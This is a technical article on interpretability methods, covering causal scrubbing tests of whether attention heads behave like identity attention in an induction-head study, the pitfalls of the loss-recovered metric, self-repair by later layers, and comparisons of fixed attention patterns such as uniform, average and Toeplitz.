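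Averaging the attention pattern over texts hides this, because the earlier copies appear at different positions in each text and attention to them is spread thinly over the average. In the average pattern that Chan and colleagues plotted for head 0.2, most of the weight fell on the current token, a little fell on the start token, and the rest was spread across the sequence. As an illustration, they suggest that if a head attends only to matching tokens in every text, the average weight on those tokens might be 0.3.

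Running such a head with the pattern from a paired text does more than weaken the real token. It also adds a wrong one. Suppose the head's OV map again gives 2 for X and −1 for Y. The real text has reached an X, so the head should write 2. At the same position the paired text has a Y, with two more copies of Y well before it, and the head there puts a third of its attention on each. The queries receive a third of their input from the real X and two-thirds from the Ys of the other text:

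1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0.

The head's contribution vanished, although nothing in the real text made it uncertain. The scrubbing procedure treated the head's attention to distant copies as if it carried separate information.

The team first tried to fix this by running heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on the real, unscrubbed text in the queries and keys. They did the same for the previous-token head, 0.0, which also sometimes departs from its average. Recovery rose to 98% for queries, 97% for keys and 91% overall.

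These numbers are good, but the explanation is weak. The hypothesis now places no constraint on what four of the eight first-layer heads do for the queries and keys, so it would have scored well whatever they did. Chan and colleagues were satisfied with the loss but wanted a claim that would allow more of the network to be scrambled. The obvious candidate was that the three same-token heads behave as though their attention pattern were the identity matrix.

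### The residual rewrite

Any head's output can be written as its identity-attention output plus whatever is left over:

h_i = W_OV x_i + (h_i − W_OV x_i).

The first part depends only on the vector at the current position. The part in brackets is the error term, which contains everything about the head that identity attention fails to reproduce. Nothing has changed so far, since the two parts add up to the original output. But an experimenter can now give them different inputs, and the team did so as follows:

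1. On the real text, compute the identity-attention output W_OV x_i of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.
2. On the paired text, run the three heads normally to get h′_i, compute their identity-attention output W_OV x′_i, and subtract. This gives the error term e′_i = h′_i − W_OV x′_i.
3. Add the two: W_OV x_i + e′_i.
4. Pass the sum to the queries of heads 1.5 and 1.6 in place of what the three heads really wrote.
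5. Treat keys and values as in the three-position version, run the rest of the second layer on the real text, and measure the loss. To score the queries alone, leave the keys and values of heads 1.5 and 1.6 intact as well.

If a head attends only to copies of the current token, its error term is zero in every text and the sum equals its real output. The loss should rise if the head's output depends on context in a way that affects the queries, because the sum then includes information from the wrong context.

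A simpler test would only replace the attention pattern with the identity matrix, so the head would write only W_OV x_i. But this would also remove the error term's average contribution. Taking the error term from another text preserves its usual average and spread, which is also why Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation.

A head that puts some of its attention on the start token shows the difference. Keep the OV outputs of 2 for X and −1 for Y, and let the start token give 4. The head always puts 0.75 of its attention on copies of the current token and 0.25 on the start token. At an X it writes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, which is 0.5 more than identity attention would write. At a Y it writes 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = 0.25, which is 1.25 more. Plain replacement drops these differences, and the rewrite takes them from the paired text:

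| Token in the real text | Token in the paired text | Head really writes | Plain replacement | Residual rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| X | Y | 2.5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Y | X | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Y | Y | 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 1.375 | 0.5 | 1.375 |

Plain replacement shifts the head's average output from 1.375 to 0.5, and a later layer that has adapted to the higher average might perform badly for that reason alone. The rewrite keeps the average but adds noise. In the second row, it misses the true value by 0.75, compared with 0.5 for plain replacement, so it is not closer in every case.

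The output of the head in this table depends only on the current token, since it is always 0.75 times the token's OV value plus 1. Replacing the head's attention with the identity matrix still changes that output. A head passes the test only if the useful part of its output is W_OV x_i itself, at full strength, which is a narrower condition than depending only on the current token. A low score would therefore not have shown that the three heads use context. On the other hand, the error term can contain a lot of information from context without lowering the score, if the queries ignore it.

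The rewrite also applies to hypotheses that aren't about attention to the current token. Chan and colleagues used it on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They believed that one head encoded the proportion p of open parentheses as a distance along a fixed direction. From the model's weights and attention, they derived a formula for the output that any given p should produce. They then split the head's output into the formula's prediction and a residual, and swapped the residuals freely between strings. The loss was practically the same as before they added the formula to their hypothesis. The predicted part depended on the whole string in that experiment, whereas in the induction-head version it requires no attention.

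### The result, and how much of it belongs to identity attention

With the rewrite, the queries recovered 97% of the loss, compared with 87% when the three heads used patterns from the paired text. The table gives the figures for the whole series, and its last column converts the joint percentage back into a loss.

| What the hypothesis lets through from the first layer | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Loss |
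|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous-token head, into the keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Current position (queries, values) and previous position (keys), with average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Last three positions for queries and keys, with average attention | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| The same, with heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 left intact in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
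| Last three positions, with identity attention for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

The joint figure falls from 91% to 86% in the last row, almost entirely because of the keys rather than identity attention. The identity version applies the rewrite only to the queries and returns the keys to their three-position treatment, which lowers the keys' figure from 97% to 91%, while the queries' figure drops by one point.

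A fairer comparison is with the three-position version, since the two differ only in their queries. In that comparison, the queries gain ten points and so does the joint figure. The gains need not have matched, because the separate shortfalls don't always add up to the joint one. In the naive version, the separate shortfalls of 49, 21 and 10 points total 80, but the joint shortfall was only 65. In the three-position version, they total 25 and the joint shortfall is 24, so an improvement in one path improves the joint figure by almost the same amount.

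How much of the ten-point gain comes from identity attention depends on how the experiment treated the previous-token head, head 0.0. In the version with four intact heads, this head also ran on the real text. Chan and colleagues don't state in words whether it still did so in the queries of the identity version. Redwood Research lists the changes that raised the joint figure from 35% to 86%: three consecutive tokens for matching, current-position output for queries and values, and the special treatment of the three same-token heads. The list doesn't include an exemption for head 0.0, which suggests that the head was still scrambled, but a summary might leave out such a detail.

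If head 0.0 was scrambled, identity attention caused the whole rise from 87% to 97%. If it was intact, two changes contributed to the rise, and how much of it came from identity attention is unknown.

The comparison with the intact heads is more reliable. The queries recovered 98% when all four heads ran on the real text. If head 0.0 was also intact in the identity version, the two versions differ only in the source of the three heads' error terms, and scrambling those terms lowered recovery by one point. If head 0.0 was scrambled, the one-point drop reflects both kinds of scrambling. Either way, the error terms contributed almost nothing to the queries, unless two larger effects cancelled out. The evidence that these queries could do without the three heads' contextual output is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many points identity attention added.

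The attention pattern of the previous-token head, 0.0, also varies between texts, but its variation affects predictions. When this head attends to a different position, it usually reads a different token, whereas the same-token heads mostly read the same token again. In "I've", for example, the token "ve" comes after an apostrophe that the tokenizer splits into two pieces, and head 0.0 skips both to attend to "I". It also behaves unusually after certain quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and " to". In a final experiment, Chan and colleagues used these rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, then swapped the head's attention in the key path only between positions of the same type. This raised the figure for the keys from 91% to 94% and the joint figure from 86% to 89%. The sorting was crude, and they say it is clearly wrong in places, but it recovered half of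 what the keys had lost compared with the version with intact heads.

### Where the result stops

The rewrite changed the three heads' output only where it entered the queries of heads 1.5 and 1.6. The same output also feeds the other six heads of the second layer and reaches the model's predictions directly through the residual stream. On those routes the heads ran normally on the real text, so their contextual output could matter a great deal there without lowering any figure in the table.

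Applying the rewrite only to queries also narrows the set of tokens that the test covers. The loss measures only the prediction after the last token of each context. In a two-layer model, that prediction depends on an induction head's query only at the last position, but on its keys and values from throughout the text. The rewrite therefore tested the three heads only at tokens from the selected list. Chan and colleagues report that the heads attend to copies of the current token for most tokens on that list, so the list favours the rewrite. Applying the rewrite to the keys as well would have covered the heads' behaviour at ordinary words and punctuation. Chan and colleagues note that measuring the loss on all tokens generally lowers the recovery figures in these experiments, but they don't give the numbers.

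On some tokens the heads clearly use more than the current token. In the passage with " Democratic", head 0.2 attended from " GOP" to " Democratic" and " Party". The vectors it collects there differ from the vector for " GOP", so its output at " GOP" depends on earlier text. Head 0.2 therefore does not compute a current-token function by the strict definition. Chan and colleagues suspect a link with "soft induction", in which the model, after seeing A followed by B, expects B after tokens similar to A. They also suggest that the head may help with bigram predictions and assist other second-layer heads, which are among the routes that the rewrite did not change.

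The experiment also doesn't test the three heads separately. It rewrote them together, although only 0.2 and 0.5 clearly showed same-token attention. A head that the induction heads' queries barely use would pass easily, because neither the identity part of its output nor the error term would matter. That can't be true of all three heads together if they account for the ten-point gain, but it could be true of one of them. Rewriting one head at a time would help, as would a control that resamples both parts to show how much the queries lose without them, but Chan and colleagues report neither.

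The method is more limited in models such as GPT-2, whose values, unlike this model's, carry position. An experimenter could still compute W_OV x_i and swap the error terms, but even in the first layer, a head attending to copies of the current token would leave an error that depends on where those copies are. In a deeper layer, a high score would support only the claim that the head's output is a function of its input at the current position, not of the current token alone.

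### Later work with the same method

Little research has built on these experiments. Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, gave several reasons in a later comment on the original post. The method is somewhat annoying to implement, it tends to make explanations look bad, and in his view the field has not put much effort into checking whether its explanations are faithful. He thought the work's main contribution was negative, showing that induction heads are less simple than many people had claimed. A reply in the same discussion listed several uses of the method on very small models, including tests of how networks do modular arithmetic and solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. The reply describes these projects only briefly and doesn't mention identity attention.

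The most similar experiment is a test by Variengien, also at Redwood Research, of an explanation of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects, that is, which of two people in a sentence receives something. It also used two inputs, with the real sentence going to paths inside the proposed circuit and a sentence with the same template but different names going to paths outside it. As in the induction study, the hypothesis separated attention heads by queries, keys, values and position. It placed no restrictions on the feedforward layers. As described, the experiment tested which heads and paths matter, and did not replace any head's attention pattern with the identity matrix. No later study seems to have repeated the identity test, either on the same three heads or on heads in a larger model, though a little-noticed one may exist.

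## What loss recovered measures and when it misleads

Chan and colleagues' identity hypothesis recovered 86% of the loss, or 97% when they changed only the queries. Both percentages come from the same formula, which compares three losses:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_test) / (L_baseline − L_original).

L_original is the loss of the unaltered model, L_test is the loss after the changes that the hypothesis allows, and L_baseline is the loss when the model lacks whatever the hypothesis is meant to explain. Loss recovered is 100% when L_test equals L_original and 0% when it equals L_baseline, but it can fall outside that range. In the induction study, L_baseline was 0.213 and L_original was 0.160, so an L_test of 0.150 would have given 119%, and an L_test of 0.220 would have given −13%. Redwood Research warns that the figure means little as a fraction and treats it as an aid for comparing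 losses.

The same ratio is still in common use. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which looks for the connections behind refusal and flattery in language models, counts a set of connections as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between two reference runs. It reports values above 100% as overshoot. *Query Circuits* (2025) penalises overshoot instead:

score = 1 − min( |L_original − L_test| / |L_original − L_baseline|, 1 ).

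This changes a score of 119% to 81% and a score of −13% to 0%. It is appropriate for testing a claim about what a head does, because a modified model that has a lower loss than the original has also failed to reproduce the original's behaviour.

### The choice of baseline

Redwood Research's general definition gets the baseline by shuffling the correct answers, so that the model's prediction for one input is scored against the answer to another. This loss is higher than that of an uninformed but cautious guess, because the model is often confidently wrong. Redwood Research chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and someone with no explanation could only say that inputs and outputs are unrelated.

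Such a high baseline makes good scores easy to get. In the experiment on balanced parentheses, one hypothesis recovered 72% with a loss of 1.22. But 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have had a loss of 0.573. If the original model's loss was close to zero, the baseline was about 4.4, and that constant answer would have recovered about 87%. The Redwood team acknowledged that the constant did better but defended the result. They argued that the scrubbed model is still as confident as the original, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that rescaling its outputs would probably bring its loss below the constant's. That is plausible, but the percentage alone doesn't show that a constant answer would have scored higher.

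*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the detailed account of the induction study, uses a baseline much closer to the original model, because only the two induction heads run on another text. If the study had instead shuffled the answers and got a loss of 5, the naive hypothesis would have recovered 99.3% rather than 35%, and the identity version 99.9% rather than 86%.

Research on sparse autoencoders has a similar problem. These networks rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few learned features, and researchers test them by putting the rewritten activations back into the model. The usual baseline sets the activations to zero, which greatly damages the model's performance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports 98.2% loss recovered against this baseline but prefers another measure, the compute needed to train a language model to the same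 loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the zero baseline.

Even resampling may set the baseline too high. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Replacing a component's output deletes information about the current text, but it can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, an induction head's output taken from another text may promote a token that was repeated there. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the best constant did 17.7% as much damage as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation.

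If the 17.7% also held for the two induction heads, the baseline would fall from 0.213 to about 0.169, and the identity version would recover about 21% instead of 86%. This is only an illustration, because the 17.7% comes from another model and task. The comparison is also harsh on the identity version, because that test inserts resampled error terms that can spoof later layers. Still, the fall from 86% to 21% comes entirely from the change in baseline, since the modified model's loss is the same in both cases.

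It therefore helps to convert percentages back into losses. In the induction study, L_test = 0.213 − 0.053 × (loss recovered). The last column below gives the probability the model would have to assign to the correct token every time to produce each loss.

| Model | Loss recovered | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.160 | 85.2% |
| Identity attention in the queries | 86% | 0.167 | 84.6% |
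| Last three positions, average attention | 76% | 0.173 | 84.1% |
| Naive hypothesis | 35% | 0.194 | 82.3% |
| Induction heads resampled | 0% | 0.213 | 80.8% |

The whole loss recovered scale covers less than five percentage points of probability, so the ten-point difference in loss recovered between the identity and three-position versions amounts to about half a percentage point of probability.

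### When the gap is small

The formula divides by the gap, so the smaller the gap, the more it magnifies any error in the losses. Suppose sampling noise shifts L_test by 0.001. With a gap of 0.053, the score moves by about two percentage points. With a gap of 0.004, it moves by 25 points, and the gap itself is uncertain too. This is one reason heads that barely affect the loss are hard to test.

Chan and colleagues used the same random pairing of texts throughout, so the difference between 76% and 86% is more trustworthy than either figure alone. A different set of pairings might shift all their figures together, and repeating the experiments with several sets would show by how much.

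Small gaps cause more trouble when an experimenter calculates a percentage for each text and then averages the percentages. Take two texts on which the modified model does worse than the original by the same amount, 0.05:

| | Baseline loss | Original loss | Modified model's loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 90% |
| Second text | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −400% |
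| Average loss | 0.605 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 80% |

Averaging the two percentages gives −155%, while calculating the percentage from the average losses gives 80%. The second text accounts for the whole difference, because its gap is only 0.01.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied this effect in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, using a closely related score for circuits, which are subsets of a model's connections that are supposed to carry out a task. A circuit that scores well over a whole dataset can score very badly on single examples. They attribute the worst scores mostly to how the score is defined, since these tend to occur where the full model shows little of the behaviour, which makes the denominator small. A bad score on one example therefore doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is wrong. So it is better to show the spread across texts in units of loss, and to calculate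 the percentage only once, from the averages.

### Gains that hide losses

A modified model can match the original's average loss while behaving differently on many inputs. Using Redwood Research's code for causal scrubbing, another group of researchers demonstrated this on small artificial programs whose workings they knew in advance. One program receives four numbers. The first three are digits from 0 to 9, and the last is either 1 or −1. It should output their sum but always adds 2 by mistake, so its average absolute error is 2. A false hypothesis claims that the program ignores the last number. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the last number with one from a random other input:

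| Real last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

When the replacement is too low, it cancels the program's mistake, and when it is too high, it doubles it, so the average error doesn't change. With shuffled answers the error is 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%. This cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve a model that makes none.

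Something similar could happen in the induction study, whose data include contexts where induction gives the wrong answer. If scrambling the error terms weakens the induction heads' response, the loss would rise where induction is right and fall where it is wrong. The study reports only averages, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

One remedy is to look at the loss on each example. In the table above, the average absolute change in error is 1, although the average error does not change. Another is to ignore the correct answers and measure how far the modified model's output probabilities q have moved from the original's p, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only if the two are identical. A commenter on Redwood Research's work gave an example that supports comparing outputs directly. A network has learned sin(x), but the correct answer in the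 test data is always 0. An explanation that predicts cos(x) has the same average squared error as the network over a full cycle, 1/2, but its outputs differ from the network's almost everywhere.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objects that divergence also penalises an explanation for leaving out harmless noise. Parts of a network can interfere with each other in ways that look random and don't change its average performance. An explanation that omits this interference will have a poor divergence, even though knowing about it wouldn't help predict the model's behaviour on new data. On this view, the test should measure average loss if the aim is to explain average loss.

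The objection is partly valid for the identity test, since the residual rewrite can add noise even to a head whose output depends only on the current token. That noise would increase the divergence and so count as evidence against the hypothesis. But the claim that a head ignores context is about individual texts as well as the average, so a modified model that does better on half the texts and worse on the other half doesn't support it.

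Ranking explanations by divergence can also put the wrong one first. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found in language models. They ranked the circuits by KL divergence on one set of prompts, and by how often each gave the same answer as the full model on another set. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower divergence agreed with the model less often. Some disagreement between the rankings is expected, because a small shift in probabilities can change the answer when two options are close, and a large shift can leave it unchanged when one option is far ahead. The result is a reason to report the divergence alongside the change in loss on each example, rather than either alone.

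Shlegeris has also suggested looking for the worst replacements that a hypothesis allows, rather than making random ones. In the program above, this means always replacing −1 with 1, which doubles the error and exposes the false claim. For an identity test, it would mean searching for the error terms that increase the loss most. However, the worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis usually is.

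A score above 100% can be a sign of a different error. Redwood Research describes a game in which a model guesses a bit that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines to answer in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round. Under the false hypothesis that the model can compute the bit in hard rounds, the scrubbing procedure replaces a hard input with others that supposedly give the same output. Half of these are easy inputs on which the model happened to guess the correct answer for the hard input. The average rises to about 2.6 points because choosing replacements this way leaks the answers into the test. Chan and colleagues' identity test avoids this error because they paired the texts without regard to the next token.

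### Functions that agree on the test data

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two functions that give the same outputs on the test data, however differently they work inside. Suppose a program works out whether 1/a is less than 1/b, and we hypothesize that it works out whether a is greater than b. The two always agree for digits from 1 to 9, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score on those inputs, even though the two disagree for a = 1 and b = −1.

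A hypothesis that makes claims about intermediate steps is easier to refute. For example, one of the artificial programs adds four digits from left to right, and its designers tested hypotheses for all 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, as it should, but hypotheses that put the others in the wrong order gave higher losses, although every order produces the same final sum. Likewise, "this part sorts a list" is compatible with any sorting method, while a hypothesis that spells out the steps of one method should fail if the network uses another.

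The identity test checks only a head's output, so it accepts same-token attention in the first layer of Chan and colleagues' model, as intended. It can mislead when a head matches identity attention only on the tokens tested. Head 0.2, for example, attended from " GOP" to " Democratic", so testing it on tokens like " Democratic" could give different results from testing it on tokens like " GOP".

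### Compensation by later components

When an experimenter alters a head, later parts of the model receive different inputs and may offset some of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They calculated how much a head directly adds to the correct next token's logit (its score before the softmax), then resampled the head and measured how far the logit fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

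They found self-repair in the later layers of many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss. Part of it comes from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that is left. If S is the factor it divides by before the change and S′ the factor after it,

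change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough figure.

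Newer measurements suggest that how much the rest of the network compensates depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared models from the Pythia family at the point where this removed 0.5 logits of direct support for the answer. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network supplied about 0.55 logits, so the answer came out slightly stronger than before. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not replaced. Much of the difference came from heads that lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict. These heads have less to suppress when the retrieval heads are zeroed. Before the zeroing, they removed about 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the small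 model could recover more.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposing parts explain self-repair in general. They studied models that judge statements true or false, and adjusted the main signal by degrees, with λ = 1 for its normal value and λ = −1 for its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind. Within this range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line,

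E(λ) = own + γλ,

and 68 of the 81 components they tested had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of them it was negative, meaning that they push against the main signal. They do so even when nobody has altered the model, and removing the signal merely relieves the pressure. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But they followed single components on one narrow task, not whole heads on general text.

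Compensation by later layers leaves loss recovered unchanged only if it is proportional to the damage. Suppose that without compensation the baseline would raise the loss by 0.5 and identity attention would raise it by 0.1, giving a score of 80%. If later layers undo half of each rise, the rises become 0.25 and 0.05, and the score is still 80%. If they take 0.3 off the larger rise and nothing off the smaller, the score drops to 50%. If they undo only the smaller rise, the score increases to 100%. A straight-line response suggests that compensation may often be roughly proportional, but Rushing and Nanda's noisy results are a reason not to count on it.

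Loss recovered also depends on the type of ablation. Redwood Research gives the example of a model trained with parts often set to zero. If one part is zeroed, another may take over its role, which makes the first look useless. Resampling the first part doesn't trigger the takeover, so the loss rises.

Little self-repair could occur in the induction experiment, because the rewritten output entered only the queries of two heads in the last layer, and no head or feedforward layer came after them. Rushing and Nanda also remark, without giving figures, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. The risk is greater in a deep model, where dozens of later layers can respond to a change in a first-layer head. An experimenter can limit this by holding the outputs of later components at their original values, or by changing the head's output only on selected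 paths, as Chan and colleagues did.

### Activations the model never produces

Replacing an attention pattern with the identity matrix can give later layers inputs unlike any in training. Suppose a head always puts 0.2 of its attention on the current token and 0.8 on a start token whose value is zero. If W_OV x_i is 2, the head normally writes 0.4, but with the identity pattern it writes 2, five times as much. The loss may rise sharply even though the head's output depends only on the current token.

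Resampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows with a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside the circle. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre and so never occurs naturally, even though each coordinate is realistic on its own.

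The residual rewrite produces such combinations. In the earlier start-token example, the head wrote either 2.5 or 0.25, but the rewrite also produced 3.25 and −0.5.

Geng and colleagues found evidence that such altered inputs affect the evaluation of circuits. They took 100 cases in which the divergence persistently ranked the worse of two circuits higher, and restored some of the signals that the test had replaced. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases. Because they had selected these cases for being persistent, the 96% is weak evidence about circuits in general. The rate of wrong rankings also depended on the replacement. For circuits that compare years, made by swapping parts of a known circuit, the ranking was wrong in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% when the replacement was zero.

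Unusual activations make a low identity score hard to interpret, because the head may use context or the replacement may have disturbed later layers. A high score is less ambiguous if the baseline is sound. But if the baseline disturbs the model, L_baseline is too high, which inflates the percentage for every hypothesis.

### What to report with an identity test

A report of an identity test should give all three losses and describe how the experimenter produced the baseline. It should name the tokens on which the experimenter measured the loss and, ideally, also give the result for all tokens. It should specify which paths received the altered output and whether the experimenter replaced the attention pattern outright or used the residual rewrite. It should also show how the change in loss varies between examples, and between random pairings if the test uses them.

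Chan and colleagues supply most of this, though not the result for all tokens or the spread across examples and pairings.

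## Comparing the identity pattern with other fixed patterns

An identity test can mislead if the experimenter tries no other pattern, even if they report every loss. Suppose a model does almost as well as before when one head uses identity attention. The head may transform the current token. But its output may also matter so little on these texts that any pattern would work, or it may mainly read the previous token and the identity may be an adequate substitute. Distinguishing these cases requires testing other patterns in the same head on the same texts. The induction study made one such comparison. For the queries, identity attention recovered 97% of the loss, compared with 87% when the three heads used patterns from an unrelated text.

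### Five replacements and how to read them

The first four replacements below keep the head's OV map and its inputs and change only the attention pattern. The fifth deletes the output.

| Replacement | What the head writes at position i | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | W_OV x_i | The hypothesis under test |
| Previous token | W_OV x_(i−1) | If it beats the identity, the head is probably a previous-token head |
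| Uniform over all positions up to i | The average of W_OV x_j | If it matches the identity, it hardly matters where the head attends |
| The head's own average pattern | A fixed mix of positions | If it beats the identity, the head uses other positions, or puts less than full weight on its own |
| Zero output | 0 | If it matches the original model, these texts don't need the head |

A sensible first test is to set the head's output to zero. If the loss stays the same, comparing patterns can't show what the head does on the texts tested. Uniform attention helps identify a different case, in which the loss depends on the head's output but not on its attending to any particular position. An average over many positions changes little from one position to the next, so a head that does well under uniform attention may be supplying a nearly constant output.

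In the example text "[start] X Y X", the OV map gives 2 for X, −1 for Y and 0 for the start token. At the last X, the output is 2 with identity attention, −1 with previous-token attention, 0.75 with uniform attention and 0 with zero output. The table gives the distance between each of these values and the actual output of each of four heads. The same-token head's average pattern is assumed to put 0.7 on the current position and 0.1 on each of the others. Each of the other three heads has the same attention pattern in every text, so its average pattern equals its actual one.

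| Where the head attends from the last X | Really writes | Identity | Previous token | Uniform | Own average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each X | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All on Y | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 on itself, 0.8 on the start | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All on the start | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The third row repeats the earlier example of a current-token head for which identity attention makes the output five times too strong. The identity is the worst replacement for this head, so a head may still be a current-token head even if the identity does worse than zero output or the average pattern. Scaling the identity by the head's usual weight on its own position would reproduce this head's output exactly.

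The average pattern fits the last three heads equally well, although they do different things. A good score for it therefore shows only that a head attends in a regular way. The identity pattern beats the average pattern only for the same-token head, whose attention varies with the text while its output doesn't. The induction study found the same ordering for its three heads, which makes the result more informative than the 97% alone.

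### Heads that would pass with almost any pattern

A model can compute a current-token function without its heads contributing anything. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a small BERT model, with four layers of eight heads, to fill in 7 × 7 grids of numbers with about 30% of the entries hidden. The grids had rank 2, so the hidden numbers could usually be worked out from the visible ones. For roughly the first 15,000 training steps, the model only copied the visible numbers and put values close to 0 in the gaps. Then its error dropped suddenly as it learned to fill them.

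The researchers replaced the patterns of all 32 heads with uniform attention, once during the copying phase and once at the end of training. These are the mean squared errors:

| Training step and attention | Visible entries | Missing entries |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000, own patterns | 0.00034 | 0.2236 |
| 4,000, uniform | 0.00032 | 0.2236 |
| 50,000, own patterns | 0.000092 | 0.0128 |
| 50,000, uniform | 0.0037 | 0.2183 |

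Copying a number from input to output requires no information from other positions, and the residual stream already carries the number forward. An experimenter who tried only identity attention at step 4,000 would probably have seen little change in the error and might have concluded that the heads did the copying. The result with the uniform pattern shows that it made no difference where the heads attended.

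By the end of training, two heads in the last layer had diagonal patterns, and Gopalani and colleagues call them identity heads. Making attention uniform in every head now made the error on visible entries 40 times larger, though it was still small. Attention had therefore come to play some part in copying, but we can't tell from this test whether these two heads were responsible, because it changed all the heads together. The name "identity head" is also only roughly accurate, since in rows with only one visible entry, these heads tended to attend to that entry rather than follow the diagonal.

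Many heads in large language models do little on a given text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compared twelve ways of finding them in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The researchers zeroed the heads each method identified while the model answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

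For most of the models, the best guide was the length of a head's output, averaged over positions and divided by the average for all heads in the layer. Attention to the first token was a poorer guide. A head can also write almost nothing by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors, and a search for attention sinks misses such heads.

The set of inactive heads changed with the input, so the researchers chose it separately for each input. They also cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. An experimenter should therefore run the zero-output control on the same texts as the identity test, and should also measure loss, because a head can change the probability of many tokens without changing which of four answers the model prefers.

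Inactive heads can fail an identity test because identity attention makes them write W_OV x_i at full strength when they normally write nothing, which might disrupt later layers. The residual rewrite has the same problem. For an inactive head, the error term from the paired text is −W_OV x′_i, so the rewritten output is W_OV x_i − W_OV x′_i, which is usually far from zero. An inactive head can still pass if nothing downstream depends on its output.

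### Constant patterns in every head at once

*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of the identity pattern with other fixed patterns. It introduced PAPA, the averaging method mentioned earlier. The researchers froze BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa, and trained a small classifier on each model's internal vectors. With average patterns in every head, scores on six language tasks fell by 8% on average and by no more than 20%, and the stronger models lost more.

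For RoBERTa, they also tried patterns that require no data, including the identity, zero output, and the Toeplitz pattern, which gives the current token the most weight and other tokens less the further away they are. The table shows four of the tasks for the smaller RoBERTa: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding names (NER), and labelling parts of speech (POS).

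| Pattern in every head | CoLA | MNLI | NER | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Own average | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Toeplitz | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
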